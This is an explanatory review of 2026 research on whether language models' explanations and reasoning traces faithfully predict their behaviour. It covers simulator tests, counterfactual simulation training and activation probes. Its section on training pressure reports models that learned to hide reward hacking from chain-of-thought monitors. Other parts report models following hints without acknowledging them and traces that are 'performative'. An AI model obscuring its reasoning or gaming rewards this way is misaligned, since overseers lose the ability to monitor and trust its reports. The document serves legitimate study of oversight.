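Training may discourage models from admitting to a preference like this, which would make their explanations likely to omit gender. With the income profiles, however, misleading explanations were no more common when the two profiles differed in race, sex or age, but were more common when they differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to explain how they weigh the relevant facts. But a model has no incentive to misreport how it assessed a stranger's income, and they leave open whether the results would hold for a model that tries to hide its reasoning.

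An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require the simulators to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

Some wrong predictions may be due to chance, because the model answers each question only once. To measure the effect of this randomness, the researchers ran two models repeatedly on the second questions and scored an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. Its normalized gain would be 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, which correspond to accuracies of about 94 and 97 percent. The real simulators' gains were about 35 percent for both models, so randomness explains only a small part of the shortfall.

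Chance could explain more of the misleading cases. By these figures, Qwen3-32B gave a less common answer on about 6 percent of the second questions, and all five simulators were wrong on 7.4 percent. An explanation counts as highly misleading whenever it leads every simulator to the usual answer and the single run happens to give a different one. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures are about 3 and 6.2 percent, so chance can explain at most about half of its cases. The gender swap result could also be due to chance. This is less likely because two models switched in the same direction, but repeated runs would show whether it was.

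An accurate explanation would also indicate when the model could have chosen either option. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. Checking that would require running the same question many times, and the test cannot give credit for such a statement.

A reader can't tell from a positive average gain whether a particular explanation is misleading. The model's stated confidence helps a little. Explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence, 10.2 when it reported medium and 4.5 when it reported low. But models reported low confidence in only about 2 percent of cases.

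### Another model's explanation of the same answer

Any sensible explanation might help a simulator predict the model, even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, both predicted that a new, low-paid employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised the combination of low pay and an entry-level job for someone of that age with a degree. In a second profile, the employee had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Claude predicted a departure. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly when given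 that model's own explanation, but incorrectly when given the other model's explanation.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

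The advantage is statistically significant for every family, but the employee example is far from typical. Another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain. This may be because models that give the same answer often do so for similar reasons, or because explanations help the simulators mainly by indicating that small differences often don't matter.

The researchers interpret the remaining few points as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models don't write a separate reasoning trace, so their advantage can't come from consulting one, but it could come from stable habits. A model that emphasises length of service when it explains one case may also emphasise it when it judges the next, and a simulator can use that regularity even if the model has no insight into its own workings. The advantage is also different from the ability to estimate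 how often an answer would recur, which OLMo could barely do when asked about its own traces.

### Explanations compared with reasoning traces

These results are for explanations that the model wrote for a user on request. In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues repeat the test with reasoning traces from the Qwen 3 models, whose full traces they could collect. The traces also helped the simulators predict the second answer, but consistently less than the explanations did.

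One likely reason is that the traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful parts of a trace may be harder to find. The researchers also point out that only the explanation responds to a request to state which features mattered. The prompt also asked for a list of the most important factors, which the simulators saw along with the explanation. In a separate analysis of eight proprietary models, longer reasoning was not associated with more helpful explanations, and the correlations were all slightly negative (−0.02 to −0.06).

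For an untrained reader, a short explanation seems to be a better guide than the trace to how the answer would change. This doesn't show that the trace contains less information, because the simulators had no practice with Qwen's traces, and in the rerun experiments there was a large difference between untrained readers and an assessor trained on thousands of examples. The appendix covers only one model family and three simulators, all on two-way choices between short profiles or dilemmas.

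A study with open-ended answers found the reverse. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a question about a Wikipedia passage, then had GPT-5-mini predict their answers to another question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini had to produce the model's exact answer, or predict that the model would decline to answer. Explanations written after the first answer raised exact matches by 3 to 4 percentage points, while chain of thought raised them by 18 to 24.

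Much of that increase reflects information about the passage. Giving the simulator Llama's chain of thought improved its predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much. The reasoning may sometimes come close to answering the second question. In one successful case, the chain of thought includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question is when that office was founded.

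The two studies test different kinds of prediction. In the employee example, the profile contains all the facts, and the simulator has to work out how the model weighs them. In the reading task, the simulator needs to know what the model found in the passage, and step-by-step reasoning is more likely to include that than a short justification is. The models in the reading task were also told to think step by step, so their reasoning may be tidier than a reasoning model's long traces.

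### People as simulators

Language models made the predictions in both of those studies. In an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also recruited 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation shown.

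When people read the explanations, their prediction accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. With 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, that is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't discussed. Sometimes a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

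Language models seemed to benefit far more than people did. The weaker of two model judges improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by about 15, and chain of thought and explanations written afterwards showed no clear difference. But a model judge could decline to make a prediction, whereas people always had to guess. On the follow-up questions that the stronger judge found easiest, the weaker judge scored only 40.5 percent without the explanation, which is worse than random yes-or-no guessing. This suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, some of the improvement may come from judges attempting more predictions once they had an explanation. The model judges also agreed with people's predictions only about 60 percent of the time, so their gains are weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

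### Omitted and overstated reasons

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two ways an explanation can fail. It can be incomplete, leaving out something that influenced the answer, or unsound, citing something that didn't. Either failure can mislead a simulator, which may overlook a prompt change that affects the answer or expect an effect from one that has none.

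To study omissions, they calculated the normalized gain on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. The gain was −0.083 for Qwen3.5-9B, with a 95 percent interval of −0.24 to 0.04, and −0.190 for Gemma 4 12B, with an interval of −0.36 to −0.06. Gemma's explanations made predictions worse, and Qwen's may have. As in other hint experiments, the researchers had selected the cases where an omission harms predictions most, so these figures don't contradict the positive averages on ordinary profiles.

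Their remedy changes the answer to fit the explanation. Another model deletes from the prompt whatever the explanation didn't cite as a reason, and the target model answers again. If the kettle explanation cited only the cracked lid and the purchase date, the method would remove the sentence about being a longtime customer, so it could no longer affect the refund decision. The gains rose to 0.211 and 0.125, though both intervals extended down to zero.

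*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) found both kinds of failure in a simulated workplace. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and inspecting could deduct up to 60. Each model gave a rationale of three to five sentences. Tafveez then took cases where a model had skipped the inspection, changed one factor in the prompt, and recorded whether the model now inspected and whether its new rationale mentioned that factor.

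| Change to the prompt | Decisions that switched to inspecting | Rationales that mentioned the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named report may exist, in place of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| The chance of a problem rises to 70% | 9–66% | 92–97% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The ranges cover all four models, except where the table names one. The models often changed their decision when the prompt described the evidence differently, without mentioning the description in their rationale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned the higher probability but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases.

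A rationale that cites the probability may still be accurate. Nearly all the rationales compared expected gains and losses, and such a comparison has to include the probability even when it doesn't change the decision. But a simulator needs the probability above which the model's decision would change, and a list of considerations doesn't include that.

The percentages come from selected cases, so they don't show how often these factors matter in general. Tafveez chose decisions that each change could plausibly affect, with 25 cases per model for the change to a named report. That change also reworded the statements about probability and severity, so the new format may not be the only cause. Across the full set of scenarios, decisions stayed the same in 74 to 97 percent of matched cases when the evidence was presented differently.

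In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which factors to vary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

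Behaviour like this may be harder to explain in a way that helps a simulator. An explanation of a heart-disease prediction can cover all thirteen features of the patient's profile, including whichever one changes next. An explanation of the coding error would have to pick out two parameter names in a 50-line script. Researchers have also begun to reward models for explanations that help a simulator, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

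## Training models to write reasoning that predicts their behaviour

The studies so far look for better ways to read the reasoning a model already writes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts of Stanford University instead train the model to write reasoning that a simulator can use to predict its behaviour. The training works well for hints, but it improves predictions by only about 2 percentage points for more general changes to a question.

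### One question through the loop

One of their examples asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. Option A is "four times as much" and option B is "twice as much". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B correctly answers B, but if a comment next to option A marks it as the correct answer, the model answers A. The training loop handles a case like this in five steps:

1. The researchers prepare two versions of the question, one with the comment and one without. Every question has two options, and 80 percent of hints point to the wrong one.
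2. The model answers both versions. With the comment, its trace just states that the correct answer is A. Without it, the answer is B.
3. A simulator reads the first version, the trace and the answer, and predicts the answer to the second version. The trace doesn't suggest that the comment mattered, so the natural prediction is A, which is wrong. The simulator also makes a prediction without the trace, as a baseline.
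4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites the failed trace. Its instructions are to argue for B first, then write that it is switching to A because of the comment. If the simulator now predicts B, the rewrite becomes a good example. If not, the copy tries again, up to ten times.
5. The model trains on the rewrite as a good example and on its original trace as a bad one.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with the updated model, for up to six rounds. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the quantity that training reduces is

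−R ln p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R ln(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here x is the hinted question, r⁺ and y⁺ are the good trace and its answer, r⁻ and y⁻ are the bad trace and its answer, and p is the probability that the model writes them. The first term shrinks as the good trace becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the bad trace becomes less likely. The weight R is 5 for a trace that changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

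After training, the model works out in its trace on the Mars question that the pull would double and notes that the comment seems wrong, but it follows the comment anyway and still answers A. A reader can now tell from the trace that the model would have answered B without the comment.

### Admitting influence without resisting it

The reward favours traces that acknowledge a hint when it changed the answer and don't claim an influence when there was none. It doesn't penalise the model for following a hint, so a model that deferred to every professor could still get the maximum reward if its traces made this clear.

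Giving extra weight to examples where the trace corrects the simulator's prediction can train the model to follow hints as well as acknowledge them. In these examples, the simulator would have been wrong without the trace, usually because the hint changed the model's answer. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 can make the model follow hints more often, while a weight of 5 kept the rate roughly constant in large models. They also train the model on its own responses to unhinted questions to keep those answers stable.

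Training may also make traces more accurate by changing how the model reaches its answers. Before training, the comment might have biased the model from its first token. Training on the rewrites teaches it to work out an answer without the comment and then openly switch to the one the comment suggests, so the new trace could accurately describe a new procedure. That is enough to predict the retrained model's behaviour, but it wouldn't show how the original model made its decisions.

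### Results on hints

Hase and Potts measure success by G-mean, the square root of the g-mean squared that Ivanova and colleagues use. The table multiplies the scores by 100, so a coin flip would get 50:

| Test | Target model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, hint types used in training | Qwen3-235B | 34 | 72 |
| MMLU, unseen hint types | Qwen3-235B | 35 | 70 |
| MMLU, unseen hint types | Qwen3-4B | 35 | 61 |
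| Medical exam questions, after training on MMLU | GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 72 |
| MMLU, hints against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53 | 57 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain was about 35 points on MMLU and 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions, covering logical entailment, ethics and law. On the entailment problems, the share of influenced answers that the simulator caught rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The simulator's predictions without the trace hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Training usually lowered task accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

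The six unseen hint types include an answer from a Ouija board and a plea from a user who might lose their job, so the model learned more than a few fixed phrases. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score by 36 points, while describing the simulator test in the prompt raised it by only 11. Turning up the reasoning effort on GPT-OSS-120B made little difference.

The rewriting step makes training much faster. Reinforcement learning alone, which drew eight traces per question and relied on some of them helping the simulator, took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78, while rewriting took two. On unseen hints, rewriting reached 81 and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words, while with rewriting it was 133. A model that almost never acknowledges a hint produces few good traces for reinforcement learning to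 reward, but the rewriter can supply them directly.

The last row of the table covers hints that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. These changed Qwen3-235B's answers nearly as often as ordinary hints (18 percent of the time versus 22). Although the model was trained on these hints and learned the training examples perfectly, it barely improved on new questions. Hase and Potts connect this to language models' difficulties with negation, but with only two options, an argument against one also supports the other. The failure suggests that the model learned to report certain kinds of influence without acquiring a general ability to notice what changed its answer.

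### Why the general gain is so small

For the general test, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. The researchers keep only pairs where the target's answer to the new question differs from the simulator's own answer, so the simulator can't succeed just by solving the new question itself.

In one pair of questions, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model has to decide whether it follows that he is hiking. It answers no, writing in its trace that he might be on a street. In the second question he is on a mountain trail, so the simulator predicts that the answer will change, but the model still answers no. After training, the model writes in its trace for the first question that he might just be standing there, which could also be true on a trail, and the simulator correctly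 predicts the second answer.

To write the more useful trace, the model has to give a reason that still holds after a change it hasn't seen. When the first question includes the hint, the model already has the relevant detail. Hase and Potts also tried putting the hint only in the second question. The model then had to describe in advance how it would react to a hint, and it ended up guessing which one to discuss. They suggest the same difficulty may limit the gain on general questions.

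Rewriting also succeeds less often for these questions, on at most 70 to 80 percent of failed traces, compared with nearly all of them for hints. The general test showed no gain on MMLU, where the simulator already predicted well from the answer alone.

The 35-point and 2-point changes differ partly because they use different measures. The first is in G-mean, although the paper's abstract calls it accuracy, and the second is in plain accuracy. Suppose hints change 20 percent of answers, and training raises the share of those changes that a simulator identifies from 25 to 81 percent, with no false alarms. G-mean then rises 40 points, from 50 to 90, but accuracy rises only 11 points, from 85 to 96 percent, because most answers never depended on the hint.

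Only part of the 2-point gain comes from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers became easier to predict without the trace. On the other two, the trace's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

Training on hints didn't help with general questions, and training on general questions didn't help with hints. The kettle customer's sentence about having been a customer for years is very unlike a leaked answer key, so there is little reason to expect a refund model trained on hints to start mentioning it.

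### Consistency as a training objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, place this kind of training in a larger family. They use "self-consistency" to mean that a model's responses to related inputs fit together, which is different from the majority voting described earlier. For two related inputs x₁ and x₂, with responses y₁ and y₂ sampled from the model, the aim is to maximise the average value of

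φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

where φ is any function that gives higher values to more consistent pairs. For chain of thought, they alter the factors that the trace presents as decisive and run the model again. The value of φ is 0 if the trace explains how the two answers compare, and −1 if it doesn't.

This version would miss many unmentioned hints. If the trace never refers to the professor, nobody would choose the professor's opinion as the factor to alter, and the trace could get a perfect score. Hase and Potts avoid this by choosing the change themselves. The two tests could be combined, this one to detect stated reasons that had no effect and theirs to detect influences that the trace left out.

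A model can also be perfectly predictable but useless, as it would be if it refused every refund and wrote in each trace that it refuses everything. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining φ with an ordinary training objective that rewards helpful answers. They also distinguish between changing a model's descriptions to match its behaviour and changing its behaviour to match its descriptions. Hase and Potts aim for the first, but the answers that became easier to predict without a trace show that behaviour can shift too.

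### When training pressure reaches the reasoning

In much reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final output, so a model has little reason to keep anything out of its reasoning. It has more reason to do so when the reward also depends on the reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that models learned to hide their intentions when training put enough pressure on their chain of thought. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes that developers should train only on a model's outputs and never on the text they inspect for misbehaviour.

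Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a training run that broke this rule, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run, which was small and not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

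If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and those the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Tracking only the vocabulary would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. The size of the effect could be quite different in a larger run.

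Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases where Anthropic trained against the chain of thought by accident. It warns that this can mislead researchers about a model, and that later models could pick up the habit if developers start their training from the affected traces.

Google's figures show that the traces became more misleading to anyone looking for an admission that the model had taken a shortcut. They don't show that the traces no longer contained evidence of shortcuts, since the ones the model didn't admit may have left other patterns in the text that an assessor could learn to recognise.

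Hase and Potts also break the blanket rule, since they train on the reasoning itself. But their reward treats silence very differently from a penalty on what the reasoning mentions:

| What the model does | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut or hint | Reward for accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it and mentions it | Discouraged | Encouraged |
| Uses it silently | Not discouraged | Discouraged |
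| Doesn't use it but claims to | Discouraged | Discouraged |

A model can avoid a penalty that depends on the wording of its trace by changing the wording. The prediction reward compares the trace with the model's answer to a different prompt, so if the trace leaves out something that influenced the model's answer, the simulator's forecast gets worse.

The prediction reward covers only changes that the researchers think to test. It also depends only on whether the simulator predicts correctly, so reinforcement learning could in principle produce phrases that steer the simulator without informing a person. Rewriting should reduce this risk, because the good examples state the influence in plain words. If other parts of training penalised the model for following hints, that training would again discourage it from admitting to them. Hase and Potts didn't test how the two pressures would balance.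 They acknowledge that their hints are somewhat artificial and not tied to any specific threat.

### What would be left for an assessor

An assessor is worth training only if it predicts better than someone who just reads the trace. In Levy and colleagues' hint test, Claude already predicted almost as well as their best assessor. If OLMo's traces had reliably acknowledged the hints that changed its answers, Claude could have read in them most of what the assessor had to learn.

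Rerun consistency is different. The assessor's lead was much larger there, and nothing in Counterfactual Simulation Training rewards a model for conveying how often its answer would recur. Pres and colleagues describe a reward that could be adapted for this. A model states a probability q that it will answer correctly, and its reward is

score(q, (a₁ + … + a_N) / N)

where a_i is 1 if run i is correct and 0 otherwise, and the score is highest on average when q is accurate. Setting a_i to 1 when run i repeats the observed answer would reward the model for stating its rerun consistency. This takes N runs per training question, which is the same data that Levy and colleagues collected for their assessor. A developer could use those runs to train the target model, an assessor or both.

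Retraining the target might also remove patterns that an existing assessor relies on. If hesitant wording or unusual length helped predict reruns, training on thousands of rewrites in one format could make both less informative, even as the traces became more faithful about hints. The assessor would then need new labels from the retrained model.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't retrain it in this way, so an assessor may remain their only option that learns from the model's record. Developers could also use an assessor to test the new traces. If an assessor trained on them still predicted the model's behaviour much better than an untrained reader did, the traces would probably contain information that their plain wording doesn't convey.

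## When internal activations predict more than the text

A probe makes predictions from a model's activations instead of the text an assessor reads. Several studies from 2026 found that probes could detect an answer, or a change in one, that had not appeared in the written reasoning. How much this helps a forecaster depends on when the probe reads the activations and which runs it predicts.

### Changing the news behind a forecast

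*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) stud、ies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict real events. Its prompt contains a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and a few news articles. The model writes a trace, then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

The researchers removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 cases from 354 questions. In another 489 cases, they added a misleading article written by Claude Sonnet. For each of the 1,792 cases, they measured how far the stated probability moved between the original and altered runs. They also measured the change in the output of a probe, which used the activations to estimate whether the answer would prove correct.

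The two changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.565 and went in the same direction in 83.6 percent of cases. Changes in the reasoning text had a correlation of only 0.215 with changes in the stated probability.

These figures aren't directly comparable because the 0.215 covers only the removals, while the 0.565 also includes the misleading articles, which swayed the model on more than four-fifths of questions. Adding cases with larger shifts can by itself raise a correlation.

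The measure of text change is also crude. It averages the overlap in vocabulary between two traces with the similarity of their character sequences. To allow for ordinary variation, the researchers measured how similar the original traces were to one another, then subtracted their similarity to the altered traces. If these similarities are 0.40 and 0.34, the text change is 0.06. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" in the last sentence of a trace would hardly affect this score, though any reader would notice the difference. A classifier trained on the text of the traces to make the same estimate would be a fairer comparison for the probe.

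### The 119 silent cases

In 119 cases, the stated probability moved but the text did not reflect the change. For 107 removals, the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points while the text changed no more than it does between runs on the same prompt. In the other 12 cases, the model followed a misleading article that none of its three traces mentioned. It followed and cited the misleading article on 397 of the 489 questions.

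The 107 removals differ from the unmentioned hints in earlier experiments because a new trace wouldn't be expected to mention an article that is no longer in the prompt. The original trace may have cited the article prominently, but the test for silence doesn't account for that.

Some of these articles may also have had no effect. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases (35 percent), but each figure is an average of only three runs. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 6.5 points from run to run, chance alone would produce changes that large about 35 percent of the time. Without knowing the actual spread, it is hard to say how many of the 460 changes were caused by the removal.

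In the 107 silent removals, the probe's estimate moved by 0.065 on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5 percent of the time. In other cases with nearly identical shifts in probability, the estimate moved by 0.088. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. A simpler explanation is that the probe uses activations from the reasoning, so its estimate moves less when the reasoning changes less.

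### A change that has already happened

To get these results, the probe needs a run on the altered prompt, and the response from that run already ends with the model's new probability. The probe can help an auditor check whether the written reasoning reflects a change, but it does not forecast one. To use it to find out whether "I have shopped with you for years" affects a refund, a shop would have to delete the sentence and run the model again, which would answer the question directly.

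A stated probability also differs from what this literature tries to forecast. The model could switch to another answer with the same confidence, and the measure would not change. Its confidence doesn't reflect how consistently it answers on reruns, either. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of runs giving the most common answer fell from 66 to 30 percent, while average confidence stayed near 50 percent.

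On the main test set, the best probe and the model's stated probability separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUCs of about 0.76. The probe's estimates were better calibrated, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points compared with 9.3 for the stated probability, but this is a narrower advantage than the paper's title suggests.

### Answers the text has not yet revealed

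*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how early three methods could predict a run's final answer to multiple-choice questions. The methods were compared at successive points in each trace. An attention probe predicted the answer from the activations so far. Forced answering made the model choose immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model seemed to be heading for.

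| Measure | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (hard science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: probe accuracy, averaged over the trace | 88.0% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1: difference in slope, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B: difference in slope, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's own final answer, and the slope is how fast a method's accuracy rises over the trace. Suppose the probe goes from 80 to 95 percent and the monitor from 35 to 92. Their slopes are 0.15 and 0.57, a difference of 0.42. A large difference means the probe could already recover the answer before the monitor could infer it from the text. A difference near zero means the two improve at about the same rate, as they did for R1 on the hard questions. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker.

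The probes were trained only on MMLU questions, so poor transfer could explain some of their lower accuracy on GPQA. But forced answering, which involves no training, shows the same contrast for R1, with slope differences of 0.505 and 0.010.

On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer over 90 percent probability from the start. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of them work, explains that "performative" refers to a mismatch and does not imply deception. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's top answer changed at about the point where R1 wrote about a difference between two versions of the language.

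The monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. Without the first restriction, it could have solved easy questions itself and often predicted R1's answer, since two capable models will often agree on them. The gap therefore shows that the text had not yet revealed the answer, but not that predicting the answer required activations.

The text did give some indication of how settled the answer was. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0 percent of steps in MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent, compared with 4.5 percent in the other MMLU traces. These steps didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading, so they are better evidence about a whole trace than about a particular step.

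### Refusals at the first token

A model's refusal can be predicted even earlier. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the activations at the first token of the reasoning in four open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Within sets of harmful and harmless requests, the probes predicted with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.95 whether the final response would refuse or comply, while the word at that position had almost no predictive value.

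The researchers then cut traces at several points and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This equals 1 for an even split and 0.19 for a split of 95 to 5. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after only the first fifth of the trace. This measure compares responses that share the same opening, so another trace on the same request might still end differently.

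The argument in these traces can easily mislead a reader. Between 15 and 34 percent of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71 to 92 percent of the switches had no significant effect on the outcome. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. Turning the reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and the set, and changed it for the rest.

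### What later text can still change

If the outcome is predictable early, the text that follows may add little to a forecast, even if it argues for the answer at length. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found support for this in nine models. When they replaced the text of steps written while the model's internal preference for an answer was barely changing, accuracy stayed essentially the same.

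A model's answer can be predictable before it starts reasoning and still change if the reasoning is altered. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five instruction-tuned models just before they began to reason. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the probes predicted the final answer with AUCs of 0.988 or higher. But replacing the reasoning with a version containing a mistake flipped more than half of the answers in every model. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps improved accuracy most, the AUCs were only 0.69 to 0.88.

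Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, which flipped answers more often than pushes of equal size in random directions. In one case, the model then supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The flips are evidence that the probe found something the model uses, although the pushes seldom changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

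Forced answers are a less reliable sign that a model has settled. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted reasoning traces repeatedly, forced an answer each time, and looked for the first point at which the answers agreed. The agreed answer was correct 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent when the model finished its reasoning. The early answer also depended on how the interruption was worded.

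### From this run to other runs

Levy and colleagues say their forecasts differ from earlier work with probes because probes concern the current run. A probe applied halfway through a trace may detect a choice that the model made only in that run.

The distinction is less clear for a probe that reads the last token of the prompt. The model hasn't sampled anything yet, so the activations are the same in every run, apart from rounding, and so is the probe's prediction. Suppose that prediction matches the sampled answer 90 percent of the time. For a prompt where the match rate is p, two runs both give the predicted answer with probability p². The average of p² is at least 0.9², so two runs on the same prompt must agree at least 81 percent of the time on average. This bound doesn't identify the prompts on which runs disagree.

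A probe can learn to predict how much a model's answers will vary across reruns if its training labels come from repeated runs. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers per question from five Qwen2.5 models and trained probes on the prompt's activations to predict which questions got more varied answers. At their best layer, the probes had an average AUC of 0.88 on factual questions and 0.79 on maths.

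They also compared the probes with a word-frequency classifier that saw only the question, which averaged about 0.81 on the factual sets and 0.64 on the maths sets. Much of what the probes predicted about factual questions could therefore be predicted from the question's wording alone. The probes' advantage on maths is larger but probably overstated, because the researchers kept only combinations of model and question set where at least one layer beat the classifier. Ri and colleagues' control used only the first word of the reasoning, so the wording of the request might still predict refusals almost as well as the activations do.

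### Access to weights and access to text

The methods need different kinds of access to the target model, both to build them and to use them:

| Method | To build it | To make one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained reader | Nothing from the target | Prompt, trace and answer |
| Assessor based on another model | Traces and repeated runs | Prompt, trace and answer |
| Assessor based on the target | The same, plus the target's weights | Prompt, trace and answer |
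| Probe | The target's weights and labelled runs | Activations |

Levy and colleagues' assessor takes only text as input, but it starts as a copy of OLMo. Given one of OLMo's traces, it initially computes the same activations OLMo computed while writing it. The version with frozen weights was in effect a probe on those activations. Full training changes them to suit the forecast. So the assessor's success doesn't show what someone without OLMo's weights could learn from the text.

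Someone with the weights can also recover activations by running a saved transcript through the model again, so a probe doesn't have to be in place when the model answers. A probe that is in place adds almost no computation because it reuses the model's activations, while an assessor of OLMo's size has to process the whole trace again. A developer could offer customers forecasts from either the probe or the assessor without releasing the weights.
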